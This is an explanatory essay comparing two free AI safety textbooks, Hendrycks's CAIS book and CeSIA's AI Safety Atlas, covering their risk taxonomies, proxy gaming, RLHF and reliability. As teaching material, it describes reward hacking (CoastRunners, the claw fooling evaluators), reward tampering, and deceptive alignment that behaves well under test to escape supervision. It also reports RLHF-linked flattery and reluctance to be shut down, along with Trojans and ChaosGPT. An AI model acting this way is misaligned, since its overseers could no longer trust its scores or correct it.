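# Free online textbooks on AI safety for general learners

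## What the free textbooks are and where they came from

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Newcomers have mostly learned it from research papers, blog posts and forum threads, but two free textbooks now each cover the field in one connected text. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (the CAIS textbook) is by Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in the United States. The AI Safety Atlas (the Atlas) comes from the French Center for AI Safety, a Paris organisation known by its French abbreviation, CeSIA.

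Both books are free to read online and more than 500 pages long, and a newcomer can start either one at the first chapter. They differ in other ways, mostly because they developed from separate courses for different students.

### What "safety" and "alignment" mean

Alignment is a narrower term than safety, which also covers misuse and systemic risks. Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who heads CeSIA, drafted the Atlas's third chapter as *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, which defines alignment as keeping an AI system's behaviour in harmony with the intentions, values and goals of the people who design or operate it. If training leaves a system with an objective that its designers never wanted, alignment has failed. If a terrorist asks an obedient system for help with a pathogen and gets it, the system has done what its user intended, so Segerie treats this as misuse rather than an alignment failure.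 He also excludes systemic risks, which arise from interactions among many AI systems, firms and institutions, even when each system works as designed.

The same chapter uses the term AI control for measures, such as monitoring or a kill switch, that restrain a system acting against human interests. Alignment, by contrast, is meant to prevent the conflict of goals from arising.

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the "Safety Conception", under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many researchers would probably agree if asked. In practice, according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, people in the field often talk as though safety meant catastrophic risks from future systems, or as though it were a branch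 of safety engineering, and they treat work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy as marginal. The definition affects who counts as an expert, what researchers read and whom governments consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor the broad definition because it would make people judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

Hendrycks takes the other course, at least as a matter of emphasis. In the introduction to the open-access edition, Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, sets aside many present harms, among them misinformation, privacy breaches and environmental damage, on the ground that other authors already deal with them well. He concentrates on new risks from advanced systems that could do large and sometimes irreversible damage. This is an argument about the division of labour, and it doesn't require anyone to deny that a privacy breach is a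 harm. Still, it is close to the habit that Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to, and a full chapter on safety engineering brings the book close to the other one as well. (The line is not a strict one: Hendrycks does include a section on bias and fairness.)

The Atlas has the same emphasis. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) begins with harms to individuals and cites a database of more than 1,000 real incidents, but it focuses mostly on developments that could become catastrophic or existential. A reader mainly interested in AI and privacy, for example, will need another book.

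The term also has a more ordinary sense. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Safety in Practice*, a free workbook for project teams, divides AI safety into reliability, performance, robustness and security, which are qualities an engineer would want in any system. The term's use has also changed over time. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* describes a colleague of its author who claimed to do alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

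### The problem of scattered sources

Both groups of authors make much the same complaint. When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) launched an earlier course in 2022, its *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* said that new researchers make little progress until they understand existing work, which is very difficult to do from a bare list of posts and papers.

Segerie, the Atlas's lead writer Markov Grey and their colleagues gave more detail in a funding application on the grants platform Manifund. They wrote that a post linked on a syllabus usually assumes background that a newcomer lacks, so the student follows its links to other posts, which assume still more background. Overlapping terms add to the difficulty. "Specification gaming", "reward hacking", "reward misspecification" and "proxy gaming" all concern systems that score well on some measure without doing what people wanted,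 and a beginner can't easily tell whether they refer to different problems. Philosophers, mathematicians and economists may also state the same insight in different ways. The application describes the result as research debt, meaning that researchers save effort by not explaining their ideas well, and every later student has to work harder to understand them. The Atlas team's remedy is distillation, or rewriting scattered research as clear, connected explanation.

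Hendrycks also wants to consolidate fragmented knowledge, but he thinks many of the missing pieces lie outside AI research, in engineering, economics, biology, philosophy and the study of complex systems. He argues that most people think about AI risk with models they have never made explicit, and he wants to replace these with explicit models that older disciplines have tested over time. This difference largely explains why the CAIS textbook contains so much game theory and the Atlas so much recent machine learning.

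Both accounts come from people with a course or a book to promote, but they describe what those people had seen firsthand. Segerie had taught more than 200 students by the time of the application, and Grey had been through five rounds of a course built on linked readings.

### From a machine learning course to the CAIS textbook

The CAIS textbook grew out of the 2022 course Introduction to ML Safety, which took Hendrycks eight months to develop. He wrote it for people who already knew machine learning (ML) and wanted to do experimental safety research, and he left out any research area that did not yet have an experimental side. CAIS also thought existing resources fell short because none had the lectures, readings and assignments of a normal university course, and most assumed a reader who was already unusually open to the idea that AI might threaten human existence.

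The book keeps much of the course's structure. The course's hazard analysis unit covered breaking risk into components, models of how accidents happen, and "black swans" (extreme events without precedent), all of which are now topics in the chapter on safety engineering. The chapter on single AI systems has sections named after the course's units on monitoring, robustness, alignment and systemic safety. The ethics chapter includes the "moral parliament", a proposal for making decisions when one is unsure which ethical theory is right, which the course covered in a lecture on machine ethics. The book leaves out the programming assignments, which were meant for the course's technical audience, and is written for a much wider one.

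In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a second forerunner of the textbook, the paper "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks". *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of existing lists of AI risks, includes it as a CAIS preprint. The textbook's first chapter covers the same subject under almost the same title. Hendrycks uses that chapter to introduce the dangers informally before the more rigorous chapters.

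CAIS put the textbook online in the first half of 2024. In its launch announcement, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, CAIS presented the book together with a facilitated online course and promised a print edition. Hendrycks posted the book as a 603-page preprint that November. CRC Press, an imprint of Taylor & Francis, published the print edition, which one bookseller lists at 544 pages with a publication date of 31 December 2024. The copyright page is dated 2025, so citations dated 2024 and 2025 usually refer to the same book.

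The printed edition is also free as a PDF, under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-ND 4.0). Anyone may copy and share all or part of the book for non-commercial purposes if they credit the author, but they need permission to distribute an altered version.

Page counts give some idea of the priorities of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. According to the publisher's page, the part on ethics and society takes up 214 pages, compared with 166 for safety and 114 for the opening part on risks and AI basics. The longest chapter, at 84 pages, covers collective action problems, where each party acts sensibly but everyone ends up worse off. The chapter on making individual AI systems safe, which many people would consider the core of the subject, is 61 pages long. The book's online table of contents also lists seven appendices on more specialised topics, such as utility functions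 and reinforcement learning.

Hendrycks still offers the whole text on the book's website, which also links to the print edition, an audiobook on Spotify and a shorter, updated course on Coursera.

### From a Paris seminar to the Atlas

The Atlas also started in a classroom. Segerie taught the Turing Seminar, an accredited course on AI safety, at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two of the most selective institutions in France. He loosely based the syllabus on AI Safety Fundamentals, a facilitated course built around linked readings. He also taught at ML4Good, a series of ten-day bootcamps in technical AI safety. By 2023, participants at the French and German bootcamps were reading early chapters of the Atlas, and the writers used their questions to decide what needed more explanation.

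The text is therefore older than its publisher, CeSIA, which dates its own creation to March 2024. Segerie posted his draft of the third chapter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. The web version (Segerie, 2024, *Chapter 03*) is dated 1 May 2024. The name "AI Safety Atlas" came later, and CeSIA was using it by the time it gave a tutorial on the opening chapters at Sorbonne University.

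The plan changed along the way. The Manifund application listed ten topics, with evaluations and governance at the end. One of the ten was agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for something to have goals and make decisions. The finished Atlas has nine chapters, and agent foundations is not among them. As Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Atlas*, set them out, the first four cover AI capabilities, risks, strategies for reducing risk, and governance. Then comes what they call the technical sequence:

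- evaluations, or how to measure whether a system is safe
- specification, or how to tell a system what people want
- generalization, or why a system may learn goals that nobody intended
- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves
- interpretability, or how to work out what goes on inside a model

Moving governance forward helps the general reader, who can now stop after four chapters and still have seen the whole field in outline.

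In a second appeal for funds in 2025 (Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*), the team described the Atlas as a literature review of more than 600 pages. That September, Grey and Segerie issued the chapter on risks as a separate paper and also called the other chapters a literature review. The description is fair, because the Atlas reports what many researchers have found and proposed, and it draws on more than 650 academic sources, according to CeSIA's *Impact* page. Hendrycks spends more space teaching general tools and then applying them to AI. The Atlas website (CeSIA's *AI Safety Atlas*) adds videos, interactive exercises and discussion guides to the text, and some chapters have live charts and forecasts from prediction markets.

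### The two books side by side

| | CAIS textbook | The Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Dan Hendrycks | Markov Grey, Charbel-Raphael Segerie, Jeanne Salle, Charles Martinet |
| Length | 544 pages in print, 603 as a preprint | More than 600 pages, by the team's 2025 count |
| Chapters | 8, plus 7 appendices online | 9 |
| Licence | CC BY-NC-ND 4.0 (open-access edition) | "Open-source content"; an early funder expected an MIT licence |
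| Formats | Web, PDF, print, audiobook, slides, videos, quizzes | Web, videos, interactive exercises, discussion guides |
| Stated readers | Readers of any background; the publisher adds upper-level undergraduates and postgraduates | Policymakers, researchers, engineers, concerned citizens |
| Prerequisites | None; readers can skip the formulas | None for the opening chapters; the technical ones suit students of the field |

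According to its home page, the Atlas is for any concerned citizen, but in the first Manifund application the team aimed it at future engineers and researchers, who they hoped could "hit the ground running" after finishing the book. The team intended only the introductory and governance chapters for everyone. The nine published chapters still fit that older description fairly well, as five of them are technical.

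The team has always presented the two books as complementary, with the Atlas going deeper into particular problems and proposed solutions. That seems right overall, since the Atlas gives whole chapters to interpretability and scalable oversight and the CAIS textbook does not. But the 2025 appeal understates what the CAIS textbook covers. It describes alignment and robustness as sharing one subsection, while the printed contents list them as separate sections of about 19 and 15 pages.

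A few other free works from the past two years overlap with these books. The most substantial is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. More than 100 experts contributed to it at the request of the governments that met at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley, England. It sums up the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well safeguards work. A reader of the CAIS textbook could use it to catch up on developments since 2024, though it is not a course of study. *The AI Safety & Security Landscape*, part of an online text with notes from 2026, is closer to a textbook in form but emphasizes guardrails and regulatory compliance.

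## How the books classify risks and teach the technical problems

Both textbooks sort the dangers of AI by cause. Hendrycks bases his classification on four points where someone could step in to prevent a catastrophe. The Atlas uses three categories based on who is responsible for the harm, and adds a list of background conditions that can make any of them worse.

### Two ways to sort the risks

The CAIS textbook describes four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use is an intentional cause, because somebody sets out to do large-scale damage. An AI race is an environmental cause, because competition pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in nobody's interest. Organizational risks are accidental and arise from the complexity of AI systems and the organizations that develop them. Rogue AIs are an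 internal cause, because the danger comes from the system itself, which may be more intelligent than the people trying to control it.

Hendrycks mostly explains these risks through small real cases and then considers how they might grow. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released poison gas on the Tokyo subway to bring about the end of the world, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. A similar group with a capable AI system might do far more damage. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project turned it into an agent named ChaosGPT and instructed it to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but it was too poor at long-term planning to do any harm. Hendrycks discusses it under malicious use rather than rogue AIs, presumably because a person chose its goal. Some of his scenarios rule each other out, so the chapter works better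 as a list of things to guard against than as a forecast.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), the paper behind the chapter, makes the reason for dividing risks by points of intervention clearer. Each category has its own remedies, and different people often have to carry them out. For malicious use, the paper suggests better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers. For a race, it suggests safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. For organizational risks, it suggests audits, several layers of defence and strong information security. For rogue AIs, it mainly suggests directions for research, on the grounds that these problems are more technical than the rest.

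The Atlas sorts risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition* separates them by responsibility. Users are responsible for misuse, misalignment comes from flaws in the machine learning process or the design, and so many actors share responsibility for systemic risks that the cause is hard to identify. The line between misalignment and systemic risk differs slightly between chapters. Segerie's strategies chapter treats interactions among AI systems as systemic, while the risks chapter counts several AIs interacting and cooperating as misalignment.

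CeSIA also grades risks by severity. Destructive risks do serious damage in one area or sector. Catastrophic risks threaten the survival of roughly 10% of the world's population or more. Existential risks are those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Any cause can go with any grade, so misuse, for example, can pose an existential risk. CeSIA's formal definition of existential risk covers only human extinction, or deaths on such a scale that the survivors could not rebuild, but its examples include a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which most people might survive. Hendrycks defines existential risk more simply as a catastrophe from which humanity would be unable to recover, which covers both mass death and permanent dictatorship.

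CeSIA's *Risk Amplifiers* describes seven conditions outside the three categories that make AI risks worse: accidents, indifference, unpredictability, black-box models, large-scale deployment, races, and poor coordination. Its example of an accident comes from the training of GPT-2, when OpenAI researchers inverted the sign on the reward by mistake, so the model learned to produce the worst text it could. Its output became more and more sexually explicit overnight while the researchers slept, and they found out only when training had finished. Indifference means that a company knows of a danger but releases the system anyway because it stands to profit.

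CeSIA illustrates unpredictability with a forecasting contest on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that Hendrycks created. In 2021, skilled forecasters expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%.

Accidents are an odd item on this list because an accident is itself a way for harm to happen, whereas a race or an opaque model makes other failures more likely. Hendrycks's scheme has a category for accidents.

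Both books cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the skills to assemble a virus, but they use it for different purposes. Hendrycks argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people. AI assistants could raise that number by orders of magnitude, and the risk would rise with it. This holds only if the newcomers are as likely to attack as today's experts and lack of know-how is the main thing holding attackers back.

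CeSIA's *Misuse Risks* cites the same figure of 30,000 as evidence that the barriers are high, along with the need for laboratory skill, controlled materials and testing. It describes a demonstration in which students without a biology background used chatbots to identify potential pandemic pathogens and detailed protocols within an hour, but also a US commission's 2024 conclusion that language models added little to what was already on the internet. This gives Atlas readers a better sense of the disagreement, though the commission was judging much weaker models than today's.

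### One scenario in both schemes

Suppose a company hears that a rival is about to launch a product. It cuts its safety tests from three months to two weeks and releases a model that manages advertising budgets. The customers want sales, but the model learned in training to pursue clicks, and it starts buying fake ones.

| What happens | CAIS textbook | The Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is about to launch | AI race | Amplifier: race dynamics |
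| The company cuts its tests short | Organizational risk | Amplifier: accident, or indifference if managers knew of the danger |
| Nobody can tell by inspection what the model has learned | No separate category; covered later under monitoring | Amplifier: black-box models |
| The model pursues clicks instead of sales | Rogue AI, through proxy gaming | Misalignment risk |

Three of the four CAIS categories apply to this failure, and none is the main one. Classifying it this way is useful for prevention, because regulation, a better testing culture or a better training target might each have stopped it. The classification is less useful for counting incidents, because this one would appear under three headings.

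The Atlas classifies the case as a misalignment failure and treats everything else about it as circumstance. This is tidier, and the distinction between accident and indifference also captures whether the managers knew. If they did, most people would hold them responsible. The case still isn't misuse, because nobody wanted the harm, and the Atlas defines misalignment as behaviour independent of human intentions. A reader could wrongly conclude that the company is not responsible. That is clearly not the intended reading, since the passage on indifference argues that technical fixes are not enough without regulation and industry norms. But the Atlas lists safety culture among the ways to manage systemic risk, so a main remedy for the company's haste appears under a different category from the harm.

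The CAIS scheme therefore seems more helpful for this scenario. The Atlas scheme would be better for sorting incident reports, where one label per case is convenient. Neither scheme's categories are meant to be strict. CeSIA describes its categories as an aid to explanation and expects real futures to mix them, and Hendrycks calls the match between his four categories and his later chapters "imperfect".

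The International AI Safety Report 2026 groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. These categories are closer to the Atlas's than to the CAIS textbook's, since races and organizational failures are not among them. The advertising model would be a malfunction, a term that ordinarily covers bugs and mistakes as well as misalignment. The Atlas classes bugs and mistakes as accidents. One example is a self-driving car in San Francisco that stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then moved again and dragged the injured person another six metres.

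Three headings are common elsewhere. Among the schemes that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews, one has bad actors, systemic risks and rogue AI, and another has societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Most have a place for people who do harm on purpose and a place for systems that go wrong by themselves, and they differ mainly over how to divide up the rest. (One exception uses misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance.)

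### Where each book puts the technical material

The CAIS textbook covers the technical side in two chapters. Chapter 2 explains without mathematics how current AI works: the types of machine learning, the parts of a neural network, how training works, and scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as developers use more data, more computing power and larger models. Chapter 3 is about making a single AI system safe, with main sections on monitoring (finding out what a model can do and what goes on inside it), robustness (whether the model holds up against attackers and under heavy pressure to score well) and alignment.

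Hendrycks divides the usual subject of alignment into control, which is about influencing what a system tends to do, and machine ethics, which is about making those tendencies good for other people and society. In chapter 3, he uses "alignment" only for control, and he covers machine ethics in the ethics chapter. In *Single Agent Safety*, the summary of chapter 3 on the book's website, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also warns researchers that work meant to make AI safer can make it more capable, and so increase the overall risk.

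The Atlas has no chapter on how neural networks work. Its opening chapter covers trends in AI capabilities, definitions of general and superhuman AI, and forecasts. Later chapters review technical background where it is relevant. For instance, *Specification* (Grey and Segerie, 2023) begins with a "reminder" of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Readers new to the idea would do better to read Hendrycks's second chapter first.

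The Atlas then goes further into methods. As Grey and colleagues summarise it, the evaluations chapter separates tests of what a system can do from tests of what it tends to do, and adds control evaluations, which check whether safety measures still hold under adversarial conditions. The generalization chapter explains how a system can keep its skills in a new situation but pursue a goal its designers never intended. It also covers learned optimizers, which are models that training has turned into goal-seekers.

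The chapter on scalable oversight covers methods such as breaking a hard task into smaller pieces and having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. The interpretability chapter explains methods for observing a network's parts and for changing them to see what happens.

Hendrycks touches on most of these subjects more briefly. He suggests that researchers could check their evaluations by deliberately hiding a function in a model and seeing whether their tests find it. He also uses an analogy to explain how unintended goals might arise. A teenager may start listening to a kind of music to fit in and end up liking it for its own sake. Similarly, an AI system that keeps meeting certain conditions on the way to its reward might come to pursue those conditions as ends. The analogy is easy to grasp, but it is weak evidence that AI systems will do this, and Hendrycks says only that human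 and AI reward systems are similar enough to warrant concern.

### A high score and the wrong goal: the CAIS version

Both books explain in detail the problem in the advertising example, where a system does well on a measure but misses what people wanted. The CAIS textbook covers it under robustness. Hendrycks starts from the fact that machine learning needs a measurable target, while many things people care about, such as justice or a good education, are hard to measure or even define. Designers therefore use a proxy, an approximate goal that is easier to measure and seems likely to correlate with the real one. Proxy gaming means exploiting the errors in that approximation.

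His main example is a bounty on rats in Hanoi. In 1902 the French administration there paid for every rat killed and accepted the tail as proof. Some people bred rats for their tails, and others cut off the tail and let the rat go to breed. His AI example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which OpenAI researchers rewarded a system for scoring points. The system found a spot where it could hit the same three targets over and over, and it scored very well while crashing into other boats, catching fire and never finishing the race.

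A more serious example is an American healthcare algorithm used to assess the health risks of 200 million people. It judged how ill someone was by past spending on similar patients. Black patients had historically received less care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. Here the proxy was flawed from the start, whereas the rat and boat examples involved exploiting a loophole.

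Hendrycks explains the boat's behaviour through optimization pressure, the total effort that goes into improving the score. This pressure rises with the incentives, the optimizer's ability and the time available. Under light pressure, scoring more points went with better racing, since the system had to learn to steer. Under more pressure, a higher score no longer meant better racing. The relation can even reverse, as in Hanoi, where more tails came to mean more rats.

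This is Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hendrycks thinks that version is too simple because it suggests that every measure fails completely. He thinks some measures withstand much more pressure than others, and that a designer should find out how much each can withstand.

Most of the discussion explains why it is hard to solve this by choosing a better proxy. A simple measure leaves things out. For example, YouTube recommended videos by watch time, and creators responded with misleading titles and more extreme content. Using more measures helps, but then someone has to decide exactly how to trade them off against each other.

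Supervisors also have limited information. In one experiment, people compared video clips of a simulated claw and picked the one that seemed closer to grasping a ball. The system learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which only looked like a grasp. A second camera would have shown that the claw wasn't holding the ball, but the number of cameras and evaluators is always limited. Designers can also keep changing the measure as people or systems learn to game it. Hendrycks compares the result to rising school test scores, which may show only that students have become better at taking tests.

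He then connects the problem to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model fail. He works through a small case. A classifier gives the probability that an input *x* belongs to class A as

P(A) = e^(w·x) / (1 + e^(w·x))

where *x* is a list of ten numbers and *w* is a list of ten weights, each either 1 or −1. The term w·x means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. For the original input this sum is −3, which gives class A a probability of about 5%. The attacker may change each number by 0.5. If every change goes in the direction of its weight, the sum rises by 0.5 ten times, from −3 to 2, and the probability jumps to 88%. (One altered value in the printed table has a misprint, 1.5 for 2.5, but the sum in the text is right.)

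The same attack has little effect when it can change only one number. In the book's example, the probability moves from 88% to 82%. The attack is strong when many small changes add up, and a photograph has a huge number of pixels to change.

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge other AI models. The judge is a proxy for human judgement, and a system in training might find inputs that fool it. The standard defence, adversarial training, adds such inputs to the judge's training data. Hendrycks reports that this often harms performance elsewhere and usually assumes an unrealistically simple attacker. He says nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage, though past work on adversarial examples suggests the attackers will.

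The alignment section extends the problem to AI systems that might behave differently when they detect an evaluation, as Volkswagen's cars did when they ran more cleanly during emissions tests. In the worst case, which researchers call deceptive alignment, a system would seek a good score only so that people would deploy it or supervise it less, leaving it free to pursue another goal. Testers could set a trap by making it seem that no one was watching, but a sophisticated system might recognise the trap. Hendrycks therefore puts more hope in inspecting a model's internal processes, which he thinks a system is far less likely to be able to fake.

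### A high score and the wrong goal: the Atlas version

The Atlas begins with a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded it for the number of nails, it made tiny, useless ones, and when they switched to weight, it made large lumps of steel. CeSIA's *Optimization* then defines Goodhart's law using the same short version that Hendrycks considers misleading.

CeSIA's *Specification Gaming* defines its own technical terms more carefully. Reward misspecification means that the reward fails to capture the real objective. Reward hacking means that the system exploits a loophole to get a high reward without doing the job. Reward tampering means that the system interferes with the reward process, for instance by altering the sensors that feed it or the code that computes the reward. These definitions separate the designer's mistake from the system's behavior, which will help readers who have met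 the terms scattered across many forum posts. They also allow for a case that "choose a better proxy" leaves out, since a perfectly specified reward can still fail if the program that implements it has a bug.

The boat race appears here too, with a picture that the team credits to Hendrycks and an added explanation of why the designers rewarded points. If a reward comes only at the end of a long task, a system acting at random may never reach it and so never learn. Designers therefore add small rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. In CoastRunners, the points were meant to help the boat learn to race, but it learned to collect points instead.

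CeSIA writes as if an agent trained with a reward will do everything it can to maximize that reward. Some alignment researchers object that a reward only strengthens the behaviour that came before it, and that the agent need not want the reward at all. On this view, the boat circled because training had reinforced circling. The distinction matters for prediction, since a system that wants reward might try to seize control of the reward process, while one with reinforced habits might not.

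The Atlas differs most from the CAIS textbook in how much space it gives to remedies. CeSIA's *Learning from feedback* starts with reward modelling, in which people judge results they needn't know how to produce, much as a diner can judge a dish without being able to cook it. A model learns to predict these judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward for training another system. In one experiment, people repeatedly watched two attempts at a backflip by a simulated figure and chose the better one. After about 900 choices, the system could do a backflip that looked more elegant than one learned from a reward that a programmer had spent two hours writing.

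Developers trained chatbots in a similar way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). CeSIA explains the steps using InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of internet text. People then write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on these. Next, it produces several answers to the same prompt, a person ranks them, and a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings. Finally, developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

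Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces much of the human feedback with a written set of principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers using these principles, then trains on the rewrites. An AI system then chooses between pairs of new answers, and its choices guide the final round of training. Anthropic found the resulting models less harmful than RLHF models and equally helpful.

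Hendrycks mentions the same basic technique in a paragraph, but mostly as one more proxy that can go wrong. The Atlas team agrees that it can, and its list of limits is long:

- People may be biased or careless, or may reward an answer because it sounds convincing. The claw experiment appears again here as a case where the evaluators were fooled.
- Even with perfect evaluators, the reward model sees a finite number of examples, and it may give high scores to nonsense it has never met.
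- Even with a perfect reward model, training may go wrong. The system can settle on one type of answer and stop exploring others, or behave well in training and badly in use.

CeSIA also cites experiments in which more RLHF was associated with more flattery of users and more stated reluctance to be shut down. Another paper argues that any training which makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it leaves room for prompts that bring it back. CeSIA notes that this result depends on modelling chatbots as a mixture of personas, so it is not a full demonstration. It concludes that RLHF is useful but needs to be part of a wider safety framework. This version of the chapter is from December 2023, and some of the technical detail is dated.

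The three study questions in the Center for AI Safety's *Robustness* chapter cover how inaccurate proxies lead to harm, what illustrates Goodhart's law, and why it is risky for AI systems to evaluate each other. None is about how developers train a chatbot. The further reading includes a *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* article on proxy failure, with examples involving dead rats, dopamine and peacock tails. Hendrycks better explains why measures fail in any field, while the Atlas is better on what AI developers have tried and where it failed.

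### Testing the Atlas team's claim to greater depth

In its 2025 appeal on Manifund, the Atlas team claimed that the CAIS textbook "condenses" evaluations, monitoring and interpretability into a single subsection, while the Atlas has a chapter on each. The team also compared its chapters on scalable oversight, misspecification and misgeneralization with the CAIS sections on alignment and robustness, but it understated the length of those sections, as noted earlier. The tables of contents allow a rough check. The page counts below come from the printed CAIS contents.

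| Topic | CAIS textbook | The Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| How machine learning works | About 60 pages | No chapter |
| Evaluations | About 1 page | Whole chapter |
| Looking inside models | About 9 pages | Whole chapter |
| Proxies and misspecified goals | About 7 pages | Whole chapter |
| Goals that nobody intended | About 6 pages, in two places | Whole chapter |
| Supervising systems with other AI systems | About 1 page | Part of the chapter on scalable oversight |
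| Adversarial examples, Trojans and data theft | About 5 pages | No chapter |

The claim holds up well for evaluations. It also holds for misspecified goals. The Atlas chapter on them has a stated reading time of 59 minutes, which at ordinary speed is perhaps 14,000 words, compared with about 3,000 in the CAIS textbook's seven pages. The claim goes too far on monitoring. The CAIS textbook has a 17-page section on it with seven subsections, while the Atlas has no chapter on it, although the appeal implies that it does.

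The comparison also omits that the CAIS textbook covers attacks on AI models in more depth. The Atlas has no chapter on robustness against attack, though its team listed cybersecurity as a possible future chapter. It mentions jailbreaks and poisoned feedback mainly as limits of RLHF. Hendrycks explains how such attacks work and also covers Trojans, hidden functions that an attacker plants in a model during training. A face-recognition system with a Trojan might work normally except that it opens the door to anyone wearing a particular item of clothing. He thinks the methods for finding Trojans may also help to detect deceptive alignment, because in both cases a model behaves well until some condition arises.

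The technical chapters don't necessarily take the longest to read. Grey and Segerie (2024) estimate that their chapter *Risks* takes 122 minutes, about twice as long as the one on specification. A full chapter can also cover its subject narrowly. In the same appeal on Manifund, the team admitted that its generalization chapter drew mainly on a few papers from Google DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It wanted to add the wider machine learning research on why different training methods lead models to learn different things, and estimated that each section would take at least 20 hours of work.

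## Safety engineering, complex systems and systemic risk

Chapters 4 and 5 of the CAIS textbook take their ideas from fields older than modern AI. Chapter 4 covers safety engineering, the study of how to build and run systems without serious accidents. Chapter 5 covers complex systems, such as ecosystems and economies, whose behaviour is hard to work out from their parts.

Hendrycks warns that copying the safety rules for aeroplanes or nuclear weapons into AI may mislead people or leave gaps, because every hazardous technology has its own uses and dangers. He treats AI safety as a special case of safety engineering and prefers to borrow general principles that engineers have applied to many kinds of system. The Atlas has no chapter on safety engineering or complex systems, but its account of systemic risk relies on the same ideas about complex systems.

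### Breaking a risk into parts

Safety engineers distinguish a failure mode (a particular way a system can fail), a hazard (a source of danger) and a threat (a hazard with hostile intent behind it). A hazard alone isn't a risk. A shark, for example, poses no risk if nobody goes into the water.

The simplest measure of risk multiplies the probability of an accident by its severity. Hendrycks also gives a longer version with four factors, added up over every hazardous event *h*:

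Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

He explains the terms using a slippery floor:

- P(h) is the probability that the hazard causes an accident when someone meets it. It rises as the floor gets more slippery.
- Severity is how harmful the hazard is in itself. Marble is worse to fall on than carpet.
- Exposure is how much contact people have with the hazard. It rises with the number of people who cross the floor and the time it stays wet.
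- Vulnerability is how easily those people come to harm. Someone with brittle bones is more likely to break one.

The formula is useful because people can often change one factor when they can't change another. They may be unable to make a virus less virulent, but masks reduce exposure to it and vaccines reduce vulnerability. For AI, Hendrycks links robustness research to vulnerability, monitoring to exposure, and control to probability and severity. These links are loose, as his treatment of monitoring shows. For proxy gaming, he counts better monitoring as a way to reduce exposure, which would make it prevention, but in a later diagram of the same problem he lists it among the measures that limit damage after an accident.

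He says the formula isn't mathematically rigorous. It is meant to show that raising any factor raises the risk, and that reducing any factor to zero removes it. A common extension divides the result by the ability to cope, meaning the capacity to recover. If recovery is impossible, the risk comes out as astronomically large or infinite. Two threats that would both end civilisation would then have the same infinite risk, even if one were a thousand times more likely. The extended formula therefore can't rank the dangers that are the book's main concern, although the four-factor version still can.

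Hendrycks also objects to the phrase "solving the alignment problem" because it suggests that a perfect solution exists and could distract people from imperfect measures that would help a lot. He would rather aim to make catastrophic risks negligible, for instance by keeping the chance of an existential catastrophe below 0.01% per century.

### Nines of reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system works as it should, and engineers often describe it by counting the nines at the start of the figure. A system that is 90% reliable has one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. If *p* is the reliability as a decimal, the number of nines is

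k = −log10(1 − p)

Each extra nine in a system's reliability makes failures ten times rarer. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.99% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it makes failures 100 times rarer, while raising it from 40% to 80% makes them only three times rarer.

Suppose an AI agent has a task with 1,000 steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the steps are independent, the agent has about a 37% chance of completing the task (0.999^1,000). At 99.99% per step, the chance is about 90%.

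| Reliability of each step | Nines | Average number of steps to the first failure | Chance of 1,000 steps without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 100 | About 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | About 37% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 | About 90% |
| 99.999% | 5 | 100,000 | About 99% |

At three nines (99.9% reliability per step), the agent lasts 1,000 steps on average, but it is more likely than not to have failed by step 693.

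The calculation also depends heavily on steps failing independently. An agent might instead misread its instructions in one run out of 1,000 and get every step in that run wrong, but otherwise make no mistakes. Each step still succeeds 99.9% of the time, but 99.9% of runs are now perfect instead of 37%. The rare bad run is much worse because every step in it fails. The reliability of a single step isn't enough to distinguish between these two kinds of agent.

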